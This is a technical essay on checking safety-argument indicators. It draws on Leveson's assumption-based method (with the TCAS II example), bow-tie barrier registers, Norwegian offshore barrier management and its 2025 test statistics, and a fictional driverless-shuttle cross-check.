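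The firm's safety argument contained assumptions about wind and its hazard list, but none about how managers handle damage reports. This omission isn't surprising, since the argument was about batteries and flight. Leveson's six classes of assumptions give the firm a reason to look for assumptions about management, although she doesn't claim that using the classes will uncover every assumption.

Not every assumption needs constant monitoring. Leveson first asks what engineers and managers can do about it, and uses four terms for their options.

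A shaping action helps to keep an assumption true. Examples are a drying agent that keeps moisture from rusting a tank, and an interlock that forces two events to happen in the right order. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail. An automatic shutdown system is an example. The categories overlap somewhat, since Leveson counts writing an evacuation plan as a shaping action, although people need the plan only after something has gone wrong.

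A signpost is a future event or change, such as new construction at a plant, that should make people review the controls. Engineers identify signposts during design and decide how to respond to each. Assumption checking takes place while the system is in service and can also catch changes that nobody foresaw.

For the charging packs, the firm could install a charger that refuses damaged packs (shaping) and keep the charger in a fireproof box (hedging). It could review its charging arrangements whenever it buys a new type of pack (a signpost), and occasionally send somebody to see where the crews actually charge the packs (assumption checking). None of these measures requires a claim about charging in the safety argument, as a UL 4600 indicator would, so the firm can begin checking before it revises the argument.

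### Could it fail?

Risk analysts usually combine the severity of an event with its likelihood, and pay less attention to events that seem improbable. Leveson thinks this is a poor way to choose indicators. Likelihood estimates are least reliable for new technology, software errors and changes in human behaviour, and engineers often make them before they have studied how the event could happen. If the estimate is low enough, analysts drop the hazard and don't revisit it.

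She asks instead whether an assumption is vulnerable, meaning that it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She classes failure only as possible or impossible, and a possible failure is a reason to consider an indicator but doesn't automatically justify an expensive safeguard.

Leveson and Thomas describe a case that supports this approach. In the 1970s, a chemical company judged a catalyst to be inert and put its chance of contributing to an accident at zero. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. Engineers designing a new plant still treated the catalyst as inert, and that plant later had a serious accident too. Somebody needed to recheck the assumption when the catalyst changed, or at the latest after the first explosion. A more precise probability in the 1970s wouldn't have helped much.

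Leveson raises the objection that asking whether something is plausible is a way of asking how likely it is. She replies that a choice between two categories leaves less room for error than a probability of 0.00000035 or a vague grade such as "remote". That is reasonable, but the boundary between the two categories is less clear than it sounds. Leveson says that any likelihood above zero warrants consideration, yet she allows engineers to ignore a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which is physically possible. Somebody still has to decide which possibilities are too far-fetched. Under the method, this decision stays crude, and people are expected to revisit it if circumstances change.

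### TCAS II, from hazard to indicator

Leveson's main technical example is TCAS II, a device that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. It uses signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft, which transmit information such as altitude, to identify which aircraft are a threat. It can issue a traffic advisory, showing pilots where another aircraft is, or a resolution advisory, giving them a vertical manoeuvre to avoid it. Leveson took part in the certification of TCAS II and documented the assumptions behind its design.

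Some assumptions are in the requirements. TCAS II has to work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. A circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles has an area of about 78.5 square nautical miles, so this density means about 24 aircraft within 5 miles:

**0.3 × π × 5² ≈ 24**

The designers assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on that figure. If traffic became denser, engineers would have to recompute the safety parameters, even if every TCAS unit worked as designed. Counting from 1990, the assumption covers only the period to 2010, so an operator relying on it after that would need a new forecast even if traffic had never exceeded the limit.

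Other assumptions come from the hazard analysis. Leveson lists six hazards for TCAS II. One is a near mid-air collision to which the device contributes, but others involve different harms, such as interference with air traffic control. Someone arguing that TCAS prevents collisions could easily pay too little attention to these. The following chain starts from the hazard that TCAS causes or contributes to the pilot losing control of the aircraft.

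1. **Constraint:** TCAS must not disrupt pilots or air traffic control during critical phases of flight, nor disrupt the operation of the aircraft.
2. **Scenario:** A resolution advisory distracts the pilot on the ground or in the middle of take-off.
3. **Control:** The pilot can switch to a mode that shows traffic advisories but suppresses resolution advisories.
4. **Assumption:** Pilots use this mode only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways, where aircraft come close to each other and TCAS would call for an evasive manoeuvre.
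5. **Indicator:** Flights on which pilots use the mode at other times.

The control solves one problem but creates another: a pilot who leaves the mode on after take-off will receive no instruction to climb or descend if another aircraft approaches. An operator that monitored only whether the switch worked would miss this, because the switch could work on every such flight.

Leveson attaches four things to every indicator: the assumption behind it, how to check it, when to check it and what to do if the assumption has failed. She doesn't fill in all four for these TCAS assumptions, but an operator could do so as follows. The schedules and most of the details are invented.

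| | Traffic density | Suppressed advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | At most 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile | Pilots use the mode only at take-off or on approach to parallel runways |
| How | Count aircraft in radar records and look for more than 24 within 5 nautical miles | Search recorded flight data for the mode in other phases of flight |
| When | Every year, and before any reduction in the required distance between aircraft | Every month |
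| Action | Recompute the safety parameters | Ask pilots why they used it, then change the training or the design |

Leveson and Thomas suggest using flight data. They also propose reduced separation and increased traffic density as signposts for TCAS. Leveson's four entries contain no separate threshold, so whoever decides how to check the assumption also has to decide what counts as a failure. The requirement gives a number for traffic density, but the operator has to decide whether suppressed advisories on one flight in 10,000 are an oversight or a sign that pilots find the advisories annoying.

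Each indicator includes a planned action because people often ignore warnings. Leveson notes that two years before the 1984 gas disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, an audit identified most of the practices that led to it, but the company didn't make sure anyone corrected them. She wants organisations to write the action plan before an assumption fails, when they have less reason to deny the problem. She also suggests that responsibility may have to lie with people outside the project, who aren't under the same pressure to keep it moving.

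The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany showed that checking assumptions about people is as important as checking equipment. Some of these checks can use records that an operator already keeps, while others require somebody to ask whether an airline still teaches what the designers assumed it would.

TCAS II illustrates the method well but is a weak test of it. STPA didn't exist when engineers designed and certified the device, and their main hazard analysis was an unusually extensive fault tree. Most of the assumptions came from the fault tree's scenarios, and a few came from the design goals and expected environment. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA would generate all the fault tree's scenarios and many more. But an analyst who already knows a system's scenarios has an advantage over one who starts from scratch, so the example can't show how complete a new analysis would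 be.

### What the diagram leaves out

An operator can use the same steps to look for omissions in a safety argument. The search can't reveal unsafe commands for anything missing from the diagram, and some hazards involving the things in it are easier to see than others.

Suppose an analyst includes the surveying firm's crew and charger. "Start charging" is then a command, and it could be unsafe if the crew charges a damaged pack. Every unsafe control action needs a link to a hazard, but none on the firm's list fits. Leveson and Thomas advise the analyst to consider adding one. STPA can therefore help correct the hazard list it started with.

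The position of the charger is a further problem. Leveson and Thomas note that control structures don't typically capture purely physical relationships, such as how close components are to each other or how fire spreads. A diagram could show the crew, charger and pack correctly without showing that people sleep a metre away. The analyst can include this in the context of an unsafe control action ("while people are asleep in the cabin"), but only if they already know about it, so a floor plan would be a sensible addition to the analysis.

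Mistakes in the arrows probably matter less than missing boxes. If an analyst draws a command as feedback, they will skip it when searching for unsafe commands, but they should reach the same scenarios later when searching for missing or delayed feedback.

A broad loss, such as "injury to anyone at a site where we work", makes a missing box less likely, just as a broad top-level claim helps to reveal an omitted hazard. The firm should therefore ask the crew, as well as the engineers and managers, which losses they care about. The crew might well mention fire, because they sleep beside the charger.

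### Too many assumptions

A thorough analysis can produce more assumptions than a firm can practically check. Suppose each of the 320 loss scenarios that Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculated for a small system depends on just one assumption of its own, and each check takes 15 minutes. A firm that previously had ten indicators would need 80 hours a month to check every assumption once, which is about half of a full-time job.

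Leveson expects engineers to deal with many, if not most, assumptions through design and planned responses, so that they have to check only that these measures still work. Some assumptions can fail only after a particular change, so signposts reduce the checking further. If one procedure enforces several constraints, occasionally auditing it may replace separate checks of every assumption behind it.

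These are sensible ways to save time, but design measures also rest on assumptions. The TCAS II switch that suppresses advisories dealt with distraction during take-off, but someone then had to monitor how pilots used it. The amount of work left depends on whether a measure removes the danger or only gives people another rule to follow.

Leveson also argues that recording assumptions takes little extra work, since engineers already consider most of them during development and need the records when they later change the system. She wrote the TCAS II specification alone, in her spare time, over a few months. This is some evidence that a highly experienced specialist can do it for a complex device, but it is weaker evidence about whether a surveying firm with three engineers could, or how much work it would take to check the assumptions for 20 years afterwards. Leveson acknowledges that her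 experience isn't scientific proof and calls for more careful evaluations, though she can also point to a NASA risk list and a trial at a water plant.

She ranks the indicators by the severity of the hazards they trace to. This helps when one assumption's failure could cause a mid-air collision and another's would cause a short delay. But most hazards in a safety analysis could kill people. For TCAS II, a near-collision, flying too close to the ground, and losing control of the aircraft could each kill everyone on board, so an airline can't use severity alone to decide which of the three to work on next.

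Some idea of frequency seems unavoidable here. Leveson and Thomas let users assign likelihoods to indicators, but say that in their experience, risk levels based on engineering, management, psychological and sociological knowledge give better results. Such knowledge surely includes a sense of what tends to go wrong. A surveying firm whose crews drop packs every week has good reason to inspect for damage more often than it checks whether its software supplier still runs tests.

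Leveson's argument against using likelihood is strongest when a low estimate removes a hazard from the list, and weaker when a rough estimate only decides whether somebody checks an assumption weekly or yearly. If the firm wrongly thinks charging fires are rare, its first inspection of the cabin may come too late, but the inspection is still scheduled, and the firm can move it earlier if a pack is damaged or a new type of battery is introduced.

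## Bow-tie barrier registers and Norwegian offshore barrier management

A bow-tie diagram shows the possible causes and consequences of one unwanted event. This event, called the top event, is the moment when people lose control of something dangerous. It is in the middle of the diagram, with the threats that could cause it on the left and its consequences on the right, so the lines fan out on both sides like a bow tie. Preventive barriers are on the lines between the threats and the top event, and mitigating barriers are on the lines between the top event and the consequences.

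The surveying firm could draw a bow-tie for its overnight charging, with "a pack catches fire" as the top event. The threats include a pack damaged in a hard landing and a charger that keeps charging a full pack. A charger that won't charge damaged packs would be a preventive barrier against the first threat. The consequences include burns and smoke inhalation, and a smoke alarm that gets the crew out of the cabin would be a mitigating barrier against both. In a bow-tie, "hazard" means the dangerous thing itself, such as a charged battery or gas under pressure. The top event is closer to a hazard in STPA.

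Barriers also wear out, or somebody switches them off. A bow-tie can show this with degradation factors, which are conditions that weaken a barrier, and degradation controls, which counter those conditions. For example, the crew might take the battery out of the smoke alarm because cooking sets it off. A weekly test of the alarm by the site manager would be a degradation control.

A bow-tie diagram is useful for finding missing controls because a line without barriers stands out on the page. It is less useful for finding missing hazards because someone has to think of a top event before they can draw a diagram for it.

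### What counts as a barrier

Two companies can draw very different bow-ties for the same plant, depending on what they accept as a barrier. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute tried to make practice more consistent with a joint book, *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018). CCPS says a barrier must be able "on its own" to stop a threat from developing into the top event, or to mitigate the consequences afterwards. It must also be effective, independent and auditable.

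According to *More Effective Bow Ties and Better Siting and Layout of Facilities*, which describes the book's recommendations, an effective preventive barrier can stop the threat completely. An independent barrier depends on neither the threat nor the other barriers against it. Auditable means, roughly, that somebody can check whether the barrier works.

According to CCPS, an active barrier must detect a problem, decide how to respond and act. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method* counts gas detectors, an operator who assesses the alarm and an emergency shutdown system as one barrier rather than three. This makes sense because a detector does nothing about a leak unless someone or something responds.

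The criteria show a weakness in the firm's original safety argument about flying. Its two controls against a flat battery, the pilot's check and the automatic return at 30% charge, each have an indicator. But if the pilot reads the charge from the drone's own display, both controls rely on the same battery monitor, so they aren't independent barriers even if each scores well in its own tests. A monitor that reads 15 points too high would lead the pilot to accept a weak pack, and the drone wouldn't turn home until its true charge was 15%.

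CCPS's committee also developed new guidance on human error, which bow-ties had treated inconsistently. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method* advises that human error should normally appear as something that degrades a particular barrier, with human and organisational safeguards against it, rather than as a direct threat. In the drone example, the threat is the weak pack, and a pilot who forgets to look at it defeats the check. This approach helps because the analyst has to work out which barrier the error would defeat. The drawback is that the safeguards against error are on a lower level of the diagram and may not meet the three criteria. A company that monitors only the top-level barriers will miss most of what it does to prevent mistakes.

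### From a diagram to a register

A bow-tie has little room for details such as who looks after a barrier or whether it passed its last test, so a barrier register lists them. The firm's register for charging might look like this, with invented details.

| Barrier or part of one | Owner | Performance requirement | Test | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger refuses damaged packs | Equipment manager | Refuses every pack with a faulty cell | Monthly, with a pack known to be faulty | Passed |
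| Smoke alarm wakes the crew | Site manager | Sounds within 30 seconds and wakes everyone | Weekly, with test smoke | Failed, battery missing |
| Crew leave the cabin | Crew leader | Everyone outside within a minute | Drill at each new site | No drill yet at this site |

Under the 2018 guidance, the second and third rows are parts of one barrier, because an alarm protects people only if they leave when it sounds. The firm still needs both rows. If it recorded only "evacuation: failed", it wouldn't know whether the alarm needed a new battery or the occupants needed a drill.

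The last three columns contain a threshold, a way of measuring and a result, which are what an indicator needs. The register can therefore supply indicators for controls omitted from the safety argument. It can also show that the argument relies on a control nobody owns, which is often a more urgent problem than an omission.

### The Norwegian rules

Norway's offshore industry has worked with barriers on a large scale for more than 20 years, and its Management Regulations have included a general barrier requirement since 2002. The regulator, formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) and now the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), explained the requirement most fully in a 2017 memorandum, *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry*. The memorandum interprets the regulations without adding to them.

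PSA separates two kinds of protection. Section 4 of the regulations requires a company to choose a "safe and robust solution", meaning a design and a way of operating that prevent failures and dangerous situations. Section 5 covers barriers, which deal with the situations that arise anyway. For example, corrosion-resistant pipe material is part of the safe and robust solution, while the gas detectors that would reveal a leak are part of a barrier.

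The boundary between barriers and the safe and robust solution is not sharp. Havtil's guidelines to Section 5 give preventing leaks as an example of a barrier function, although leak prevention consists mostly of sound design and maintenance. PSA also notes that a platform's structure belongs mainly to the safe and robust solution but acts as a barrier when a ship hits it.

A barrier function is the task of a barrier, such as preventing ignition. Barrier elements carry out this task, and the regulator, PSA, distinguishes three kinds. Technical elements are equipment and systems, organisational elements are people with defined roles and the competence to fill them, and operational elements are the actions those people take. PSA summarises how they fit together as "who does what with which equipment" when something goes wrong.

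PSA doesn't accept a procedure as a barrier element, although a procedure may describe what the operator has to do. It also doesn't accept a safe job analysis, in which a crew reviews the risks of a task before starting it. PSA had found a widespread belief that anything that might help is a barrier, which makes it difficult to set verifiable requirements. Its position is similar to that of CCPS but gives people a more prominent place. In Norway, an operator who has to open a valve is a barrier element, with requirements of their own.

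Under Havtil's guidelines, independence means that one fault or incident should not disable several important barriers. The firm's two battery controls would not meet this requirement either.

### One gas leak, from function to strategy

PSA gives the example of a gas leak on a platform. The overall barrier function is to reduce the risk of explosion, and one of its sub-functions is to reduce the duration and size of leaks. To do this, the platform must detect the leak, isolate the leaking section and lower the pressure in it. In the example, gas detection automatically disconnects sources of ignition and shuts down production. The control room operator can then relieve the pressure by hand, which sends the gas in the section to the flare so that less escapes through the hole.

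The table breaks pressure relief down by element. The elements and most of the influencing factors follow PSA's examples. The 99% requirement matches an industry norm for the valves, and the other requirements are invented.

| | Barrier element | Performance requirement | Performance-influencing factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Control panel, relief valves, flare drum and flare stack | Valves pass at least 99% of tests | Age, quality of materials, maintenance |
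| Organisational | Control room operator | A person trained for this task is always at the panel | Workload, familiarity with the plant, unclear responsibilities |
| Operational | Operator recognises the leak and starts pressure relief | Within 2 minutes of a confirmed alarm | Noise, quality of procedures, scope of drills |

A performance requirement has to be verifiable, though PSA allows qualitative judgments as well as numbers. For example, attending a course doesn't always show that an operator can do the job, so the company may have to assess the operator's actual competence.

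Requirements can concern a barrier's functionality, integrity or robustness. Functionality is the barrier's effect on events, in this case whether the pressure falls fast enough to make a difference. Integrity is whether the valves and the operator are in place and ready. Robustness is whether the barrier copes when the situation differs somewhat from the expected one, such as when a leak has already damaged a cable. If a valve opens in every test, that is some evidence of integrity, but it may be little evidence that the pipe to the flare is wide enough.

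Performance-influencing factors are worth monitoring because they can change before a barrier element fails. If a control room post stays vacant for three months, the remaining operators may still pass their next drill, but someone should monitor their workload. PSA suggests interviewing operators and maintenance staff to find the factors that matter most, and listing only those with a significant effect.

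The barrier strategy sets out, for each area of the platform, which dangerous situations could arise, which barrier functions are to handle them and where to find the requirements. It should also identify the assumptions each barrier depends on. For instance, a risk analysis may assume that the company tests and maintains its equipment on time. If maintenance falls behind, that assumption is false even if a valve passes its next test.

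This makes a strategy more useful than a bare register for checking a safety argument. PSA gives the size of supply vessels as an example of a limit set during design that has to be passed on to the people who run the platform. A register might list the structure's ability to survive a collision with a ship of a certain size. If larger ships start to visit, the unchanged structure would still pass any inspection, but it may no longer be strong enough. A reader of the strategy would find this problem under its assumptions.

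### What the tests found in 2025

Since 2002, companies have reported tests of barrier elements for Havtil's annual survey of risk levels, known by its Norwegian initials, RNNP. The latest edition, *Risikonivå i norsk petroleumsvirksomhet* (2026), covers 2025. Its test results from production facilities are among the largest published datasets on how barriers perform in service.

The table gives the failure share in two ways. The total share divides all failures by all tests, while the mean share is the average of the facilities' own shares. With xⱼ failures in yⱼ tests at facility j, and n facilities:

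**total share = Σxⱼ ÷ Σyⱼ**

**mean share = (1/n) × Σ(xⱼ ÷ yⱼ)**

| Barrier element | Tests | Failures | Total share | Mean share | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 33,004 | 42 | 0.13% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 17,386 | 51 | 0.29% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Emergency shutdown valves on risers | 1,316 | 10 | 0.76% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Wing and master valves on wells | 18,101 | 130 | 0.72% | 0.7% | 2% |
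| Downhole safety valves | 7,316 | 205 | 2.80% | 1.9% | 2% |
| Blowdown valves for pressure relief | 3,279 | 36 | 1.10% | 1.4% | 1% |
| Pressure safety valves | 5,028 | 111 | 2.21% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Blowout preventers | 2,915 | 16 | 0.55% | 0.6% | None |
| Deluge valves for fire water | 1,940 | 22 | 1.13% | 1.2% | 1% |
| Fire pumps, start test | 5,069 | 21 | 0.41% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Most elements work in the great majority of tests, and the detectors do especially well. Blowdown valves, which provide the pressure relief in the gas-leak example, are a persistent weak point. Their mean share of failures was above the norm in 2025, as in nearly every year since 2011, and 20 of the 65 facilities that tested them exceeded it.

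The two averages give different results for two kinds of valve. Shutdown valves on risers, the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed, meet the norm by total share but not by mean share. Downhole safety valves, which can close a well below the seabed, meet it by mean share but not by total share. The total share gives most weight to facilities that carry out many tests, while the mean share gives every facility equal weight. Neither is wrong, but a company that could choose between them after seeing the results could report that either kind of valve met the norm.

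Small numbers are a further difficulty. Facilities carried out an average of only 12 closure tests on riser valves, so one failure in 12 gives a share of 8.3%, more than eight times the norm. Suppose every valve had exactly a 1% chance of failing a test. The chance that a facility with 12 tests would still record at least one failure, and so exceed the norm, is:

**1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%**

This would put about eight of 70 facilities over the norm in a typical year by chance alone. Six exceeded it in 2025. A regulator that singled out those six based on one year's figures could easily pick the wrong platforms. The long-run figures are harder to explain by chance, since the mean share for closure tests from 2007 to 2025 was 2.0%, twice the norm.

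The interval between tests also affects the figures. If a detector fails on average once in 100 years, about 1% of yearly tests will find a failure, but only about 0.5% of half-yearly tests will. A company could therefore halve its failure share by testing the same detectors twice as often. The extra tests would have a real benefit, because they would find failed detectors sooner. But two companies with the same share may have equipment of different quality. Havtil has observed differences in test intervals but hasn't examined their effect.

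Offshore operators have instead reported fewer gas detector tests, down from 29,974 in 2013 to 17,386 in 2025. They attribute part of the recent decline to changes in test intervals. Longer intervals should have raised the share of tests that fail, but it fell from 0.67% to 0.29%. The detectors have probably become more reliable, unless companies have also changed what they record as a failure. Havtil knows that operators define failure somewhat differently for pressure safety valves.

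A better test can make a barrier look worse. On mobile units such as drilling rigs, the failure share for watertight doors rose steeply in 2025 because some units had begun using a new, more accurate test of whether the doors were watertight. Some doors that passed the older test had probably been leaking. Havtil's English summary reports no failed doors on mobile units in 2025, but the main report gives that figure for production facilities.

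The norms also need to be interpreted with care, because the industry sets them itself. In 2016 it doubled the norm for blowdown valves from 0.5% to 1%. The mean share of 1.4% in 2025 is therefore 1.4 times the present norm but nearly three times the old one. The old norm may have been unrealistic, but raising it did not change how the valves perform.

Havtil describes these test results as leading indicators, which seems fair because they can reveal a broken valve before anyone needs it. Havtil's director general, Sigve Knudsen, said when the survey came out that such indicators offer "no guarantee for the future". The tests can't show how often a barrier would succeed in a real leak, and there are few real events to compare them with. In 2025 the Norwegian shelf had only five hydrocarbon leaks of the kind the survey counts, and none ignited.

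### The people in the barrier

The largest gap in these data is the human contribution to barriers. PSA updated its memorandum in 2017 partly because its audits had found that companies identified this contribution only to a limited extent and focused mainly on equipment.

The test data show the same imbalance. Pressure relief in PSA's example depends on a detector, a valve and an operator, but the survey has failure shares only for the first two. If failures are independent and the detector and valve fail as often as the 2025 mean shares suggest, both work in 0.995 × 0.986, or about 98.1%, of cases. If the operator also acts in time on 19 occasions out of 20, the whole barrier works about 93.2% of the time, and the operator accounts for almost three-quarters of its failures. The 19 out of 20 is an invented figure, and the survey doesn't show whether the true one is better or worse. A real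 platform also has several detectors in each area.

The survey does measure how quickly people gather in muster drills, in which everyone on board goes to the place assigned to them for an emergency. They met the time limit in 1,269 of 1,371 drills in 2025, or 92.6%. The 7.4% failure rate is higher than any in the table of equipment tests, but the comparison is rough because companies set their own limits, which range from 3 to 25 minutes. Havtil sees reason to believe people would be no quicker in a real accident.

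PSA points out that people are better than technical systems at recognising new patterns and handling unforeseen situations. A register that leaves people out therefore omits the elements most likely to help with a hazard the company has not foreseen. Companies understandably prefer to list equipment, because it is easy to record whether a valve opens.

Havtil, the regulator, tried to correct this in a 2026 report on maritime incidents. It had found repeated breaches of the rules on stability, watertight integrity, ballast systems and positioning, along with weaknesses in how the industry managed its barriers. The report sets out a framework for identifying each barrier function and the patterns of behaviour associated with it, and a model for training people in their part. Under this framework, a register entry for a ballast system, which keeps a floating platform upright, would need to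 cover what the operator does when the platform starts to tilt as well as the condition of the pumps and valves.

The ballast system also shows why the change is needed. Mobile units reported about 17,000 ballast valve tests in 2025, with a mean failure rate well below 1%, and Havtil considered the valves to be in good condition. Yet its audits keep finding breaches in ballast systems, among other areas. Both findings can be true, because a valve can work in every test while its operators lack the training to use it in time.

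### Other omissions in a register

A list confined to Section 5 barriers also excludes much of what keeps normal operation safe. For the surveying firm, the best protection against a charging fire is to put the charger in a shed away from the cabin, so that nobody sleeps beside a burning pack. Under the Norwegian distinction, this placement would count as part of the safe and robust solution, not as a barrier. A register that listed only the smoke alarm and the evacuation could still show both as green after the crew moved the charger back into the cabin on a cold night.

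PSA recognises that companies must monitor both kinds of protection, and it states in its memorandum that maintenance must preserve the safe and robust solution as well as the barriers. An operator who uses a barrier register as the outside list for checking indicators should therefore add the main Section 4 measures and the assumptions in the barrier strategy, because the comparison will otherwise miss them.

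Routine tests provide even narrower data. For fire, the survey's tests cover active protection, such as deluge valves and pumps. PSA normally prefers passive barriers, such as fire walls, because nobody has to activate them, but a fire wall can't be activated in a monthly test. Its condition appears only in the maintenance figures, if at all. According to Havtil's summary, companies reported less outstanding work on surfaces, passive fire protection and insulation than the regulator's own audits of some operators indicated. An operator relying on its own figures might therefore think its fire walls are in better condition than they are.

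Other maintenance figures suggest a possible problem that the valve tests would not yet show. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, reaching its highest level since 2015. The safety-critical part of the backlog fell somewhat, though several facilities were still behind their own schedules for this work. In the survey's questionnaire, more than 40% of respondents thought that inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe. Only about a quarter of offshore workers answered, but their responses provide some check on the companies' test reports because they come from a different source.

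Completing every row wouldn't remove all these problems, because some dangers arise from several rows in combination. PSA gives the example of a safety-critical valve where one department is responsible for the valve, a second for its instruments and a third for the pipe. Each department may report a small defect that seems tolerable, but together the three defects can stop the barrier from working. PSA wants companies to assess such defects jointly. It also warns that without committed managers, barrier management soon becomes a static display of indicators that only documents "how good we are", a weakness the coverage score shares.

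In a September 2025 audit of the Nyhamna gas plant, Havtil found a severely weakened barrier function in the emergency shutdown valves on the pipelines from the Ormen Lange gas field. It also found poor documentation and follow-up of performance requirements. Such valves should go to a safe position and stay there if something in the system fails, but Havtil's audit report concluded that the weakness could prevent this and undermine important assumptions in the risk analyses. The companies involved already knew about the weakness and were working on a solution. If a register recorded only whether a valve closes on command, the valve could pass while its fail-safe function was impaired, so the test has to match what the barrier is supposed to do.

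PSA applies its method to intruders, with cameras as technical elements and guards who must verify an alarm and notify the police within two minutes. It considers the principles equally relevant to cybersecurity. Independence is harder to achieve against deliberate attacks, because two systems that almost never fail by chance in the same hour could both stop working if somebody breaks into a network they share. A register for barriers run by software should therefore record what they share, including networks, passwords and suppliers.

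### How independent is a register?

Under the Norwegian method, a company identifies its barriers from its picture of the risks on the platform, which it builds partly from risk analyses. If the safety argument is based on the same analyses, the barrier register isn't an independent reference.

Norway's system offers a partial remedy. For its annual survey, Havtil keeps a list of defined situations of hazard and accident, including ships on a collision course, dropped objects and a full loss of power. The list comes from outside the company and draws on incidents across the industry. A platform operator whose safety argument covered gas leaks thoroughly but never mentioned drifting ships would find the omission within minutes by comparing the argument with the list.

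The list is generic, so it can't reveal a hazard peculiar to one platform, and PSA wants companies to identify dangerous situations separately for each facility, area and operation. PSA accepts that no company can be sure it has identified every future incident, which is one reason it asks for barriers with a safety margin. Such a barrier may protect people against a hazard nobody listed. For example, a fire alarm in the surveying firm's cabin would wake the crew whether the fire started in the charger or the kitchen. An operator comparing a register with a safety argument should therefore ask which unlisted events each barrier might handle, because a barrier that might handle several events should have an indicator even if it is needed in the argument for only one.

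## A worked cross-check of an indicator set

The surveying firm could compare the ten elements of its argument with an outside list in an afternoon. A larger argument needs a more structured procedure, because people can count one danger twice, overlook a match or explain away an awkward difference. The example below uses a driverless shuttle whose design, operator and figures are all fictional. The procedure is one reasonable way to do the check, not an established standard.

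The closest precedent comes from British defence procurement. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes a comparison of the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply the same military equipment. It is a precedent only for matching two lists, because the comparison didn't involve indicators.

### The shuttle and its four indicators

The shuttle carries up to eight passengers around a hospital site at no more than 20 km/h. It has automatic doors and no staff on board. If it stops and can't determine whether to continue, it calls a remote assistant in a control room, who looks at its camera images and can command it to resume.

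The operator's safety argument covers four topics, and each has an indicator.

| Topic | Indicator and threshold |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian detection | Pedestrians ahead whom the shuttle detects only within 15 metres: at most 1 in 10,000 |
| Braking | Stopping distance from 20 km/h in a weekly test: at most 7 metres |
| Route limits | Minutes outside the approved route: none |
| Assistant response time | Calls that an assistant answers within 10 seconds: at least 99% |

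Within these topics, the argument addresses 30 scenarios, or ways the shuttle could hurt somebody. One indicator can cover several scenarios. For example, a longer stopping distance would reveal worn brake pads or a brake fluid leak. The four indicators together cover 27 of the 30 scenarios, so the coverage score is 90%.

### Fixing the scope and freezing both lists

The operator first writes down which places, times and people the check covers. It shouldn't take this scope from the argument's own topics. "Driving along the route", which would seem natural to whoever wrote the argument, leaves out the minutes at each stop when passengers get on and off. The operator chooses "everyone in or near the shuttle, from when it leaves the depot until it returns", and adds the software version and the current route map. This scope excludes charging and repairs at the depot, so the check can't reveal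 omissions there.

A second team then lists the ways the shuttle could hurt somebody. Its members read the design documents, ride the shuttle and spend a shift beside an assistant. They may also question the engineers about the design. But to keep their list independent, they don't see the safety argument until they have given a dated copy of the list to somebody outside both teams.

The team that wrote the argument has to freeze its version on the same day. Otherwise the team could hear about a new hazard and add it, and the comparison would no longer show that they had missed it.

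Producing the second list takes the most work. The contractors in Caseley and colleagues' case spent 344 and 350 hours on three early safety tasks, one of which was the preliminary hazard list. Each total is about nine weeks' work for one person. Caseley and colleagues found that comparing the lists was neither difficult nor costly.

### A command and an interlock that the argument left out

The second team uses STPA to analyse the shuttle's commands. The assistant is one of the controllers in the team's diagram, and "resume" is one of its commands. Leveson and Thomas judge commands in a worst-case environment, so the team can't dismiss a dangerous command by arguing that people usually step back in time. One of the team's entries reads, "The assistant gives the resume command while a person is touching the shuttle."

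This could happen when a visitor gets off and the strap of her bag catches in the closing door. The door motor registers brief resistance, so the shuttle waits and calls the assistant. The assistant looks at the front camera, sees an empty road and sends the command after four seconds. The pedestrian detector doesn't help because it covers only the area ahead, not the strip of ground beside the doors.

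Every part of the shuttle has worked as designed, and the call counts in favour of the response-time indicator. That indicator may make the hazard worse, because an assistant who must answer within ten seconds has a reason not to open the side-camera pictures.

Before sending the command, the assistant must know that nobody is touching the shuttle, which the front camera can't show. The team records this missing feedback as the cause, which also suggests a repair.

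For equipment, the team uses a barrier register that the workshop compiled from the door supplier's manuals. It includes an interlock that keeps the motor from starting until both doors signal that they are closed and locked. The register lists an owner, a performance requirement and a yearly test for the interlock, but no claim in the safety argument mentions it. The people who wrote the argument probably thought of the interlock as part of the door.

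The operator relies on this interlock whenever the shuttle leaves a stop. Mechanics can bypass it with a key to move the shuttle around the workshop. If somebody forgot to turn the key back, the shuttle could drive off with a door open while all four indicators stayed within their thresholds.

The interlock wouldn't have protected the visitor, since a door can close and lock on a thin strap. The team therefore needs separate entries for the unsafe command and the interlock, although both concern the doors.

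### Bringing both lists to the same level of detail

Two hazard lists can describe the same dangers and still look quite different. In Caseley and colleagues' case, one contractor had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications, while the other had a single entry, "human error". Counting the entries would give three hazards on one list and one on the other, though the contractors may have had much the same problems in mind. Caseley and colleagues found such entries the hardest to match.

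The shuttle's operator adopts the rule that each entry is one hazard with one cause. "The brakes don't stop the shuttle in time" becomes several entries, such as one for worn pads and another for wet leaves. The operator lists each control as the scenario in which it fails, so the interlock becomes "the shuttle starts with a door open because somebody left the interlock bypassed". Under this rule, the argument has 30 scenarios and the second team's list has 36.

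Comparing the hazards before their causes saves time. If the argument omits the hazard of the shuttle moving off while somebody is touching it, nobody needs to search the argument for that hazard's causes. STPA makes this easy because Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with an abstract diagram and adding detail later.

### Matching in both directions

Someone from neither team now looks in the argument for each scenario on the second team's list, to find what the argument omits. The same person then looks on the list for each scenario in the argument, to find what the second team missed. This second search gives the operator the best evidence it will get about how good its independent reference is.

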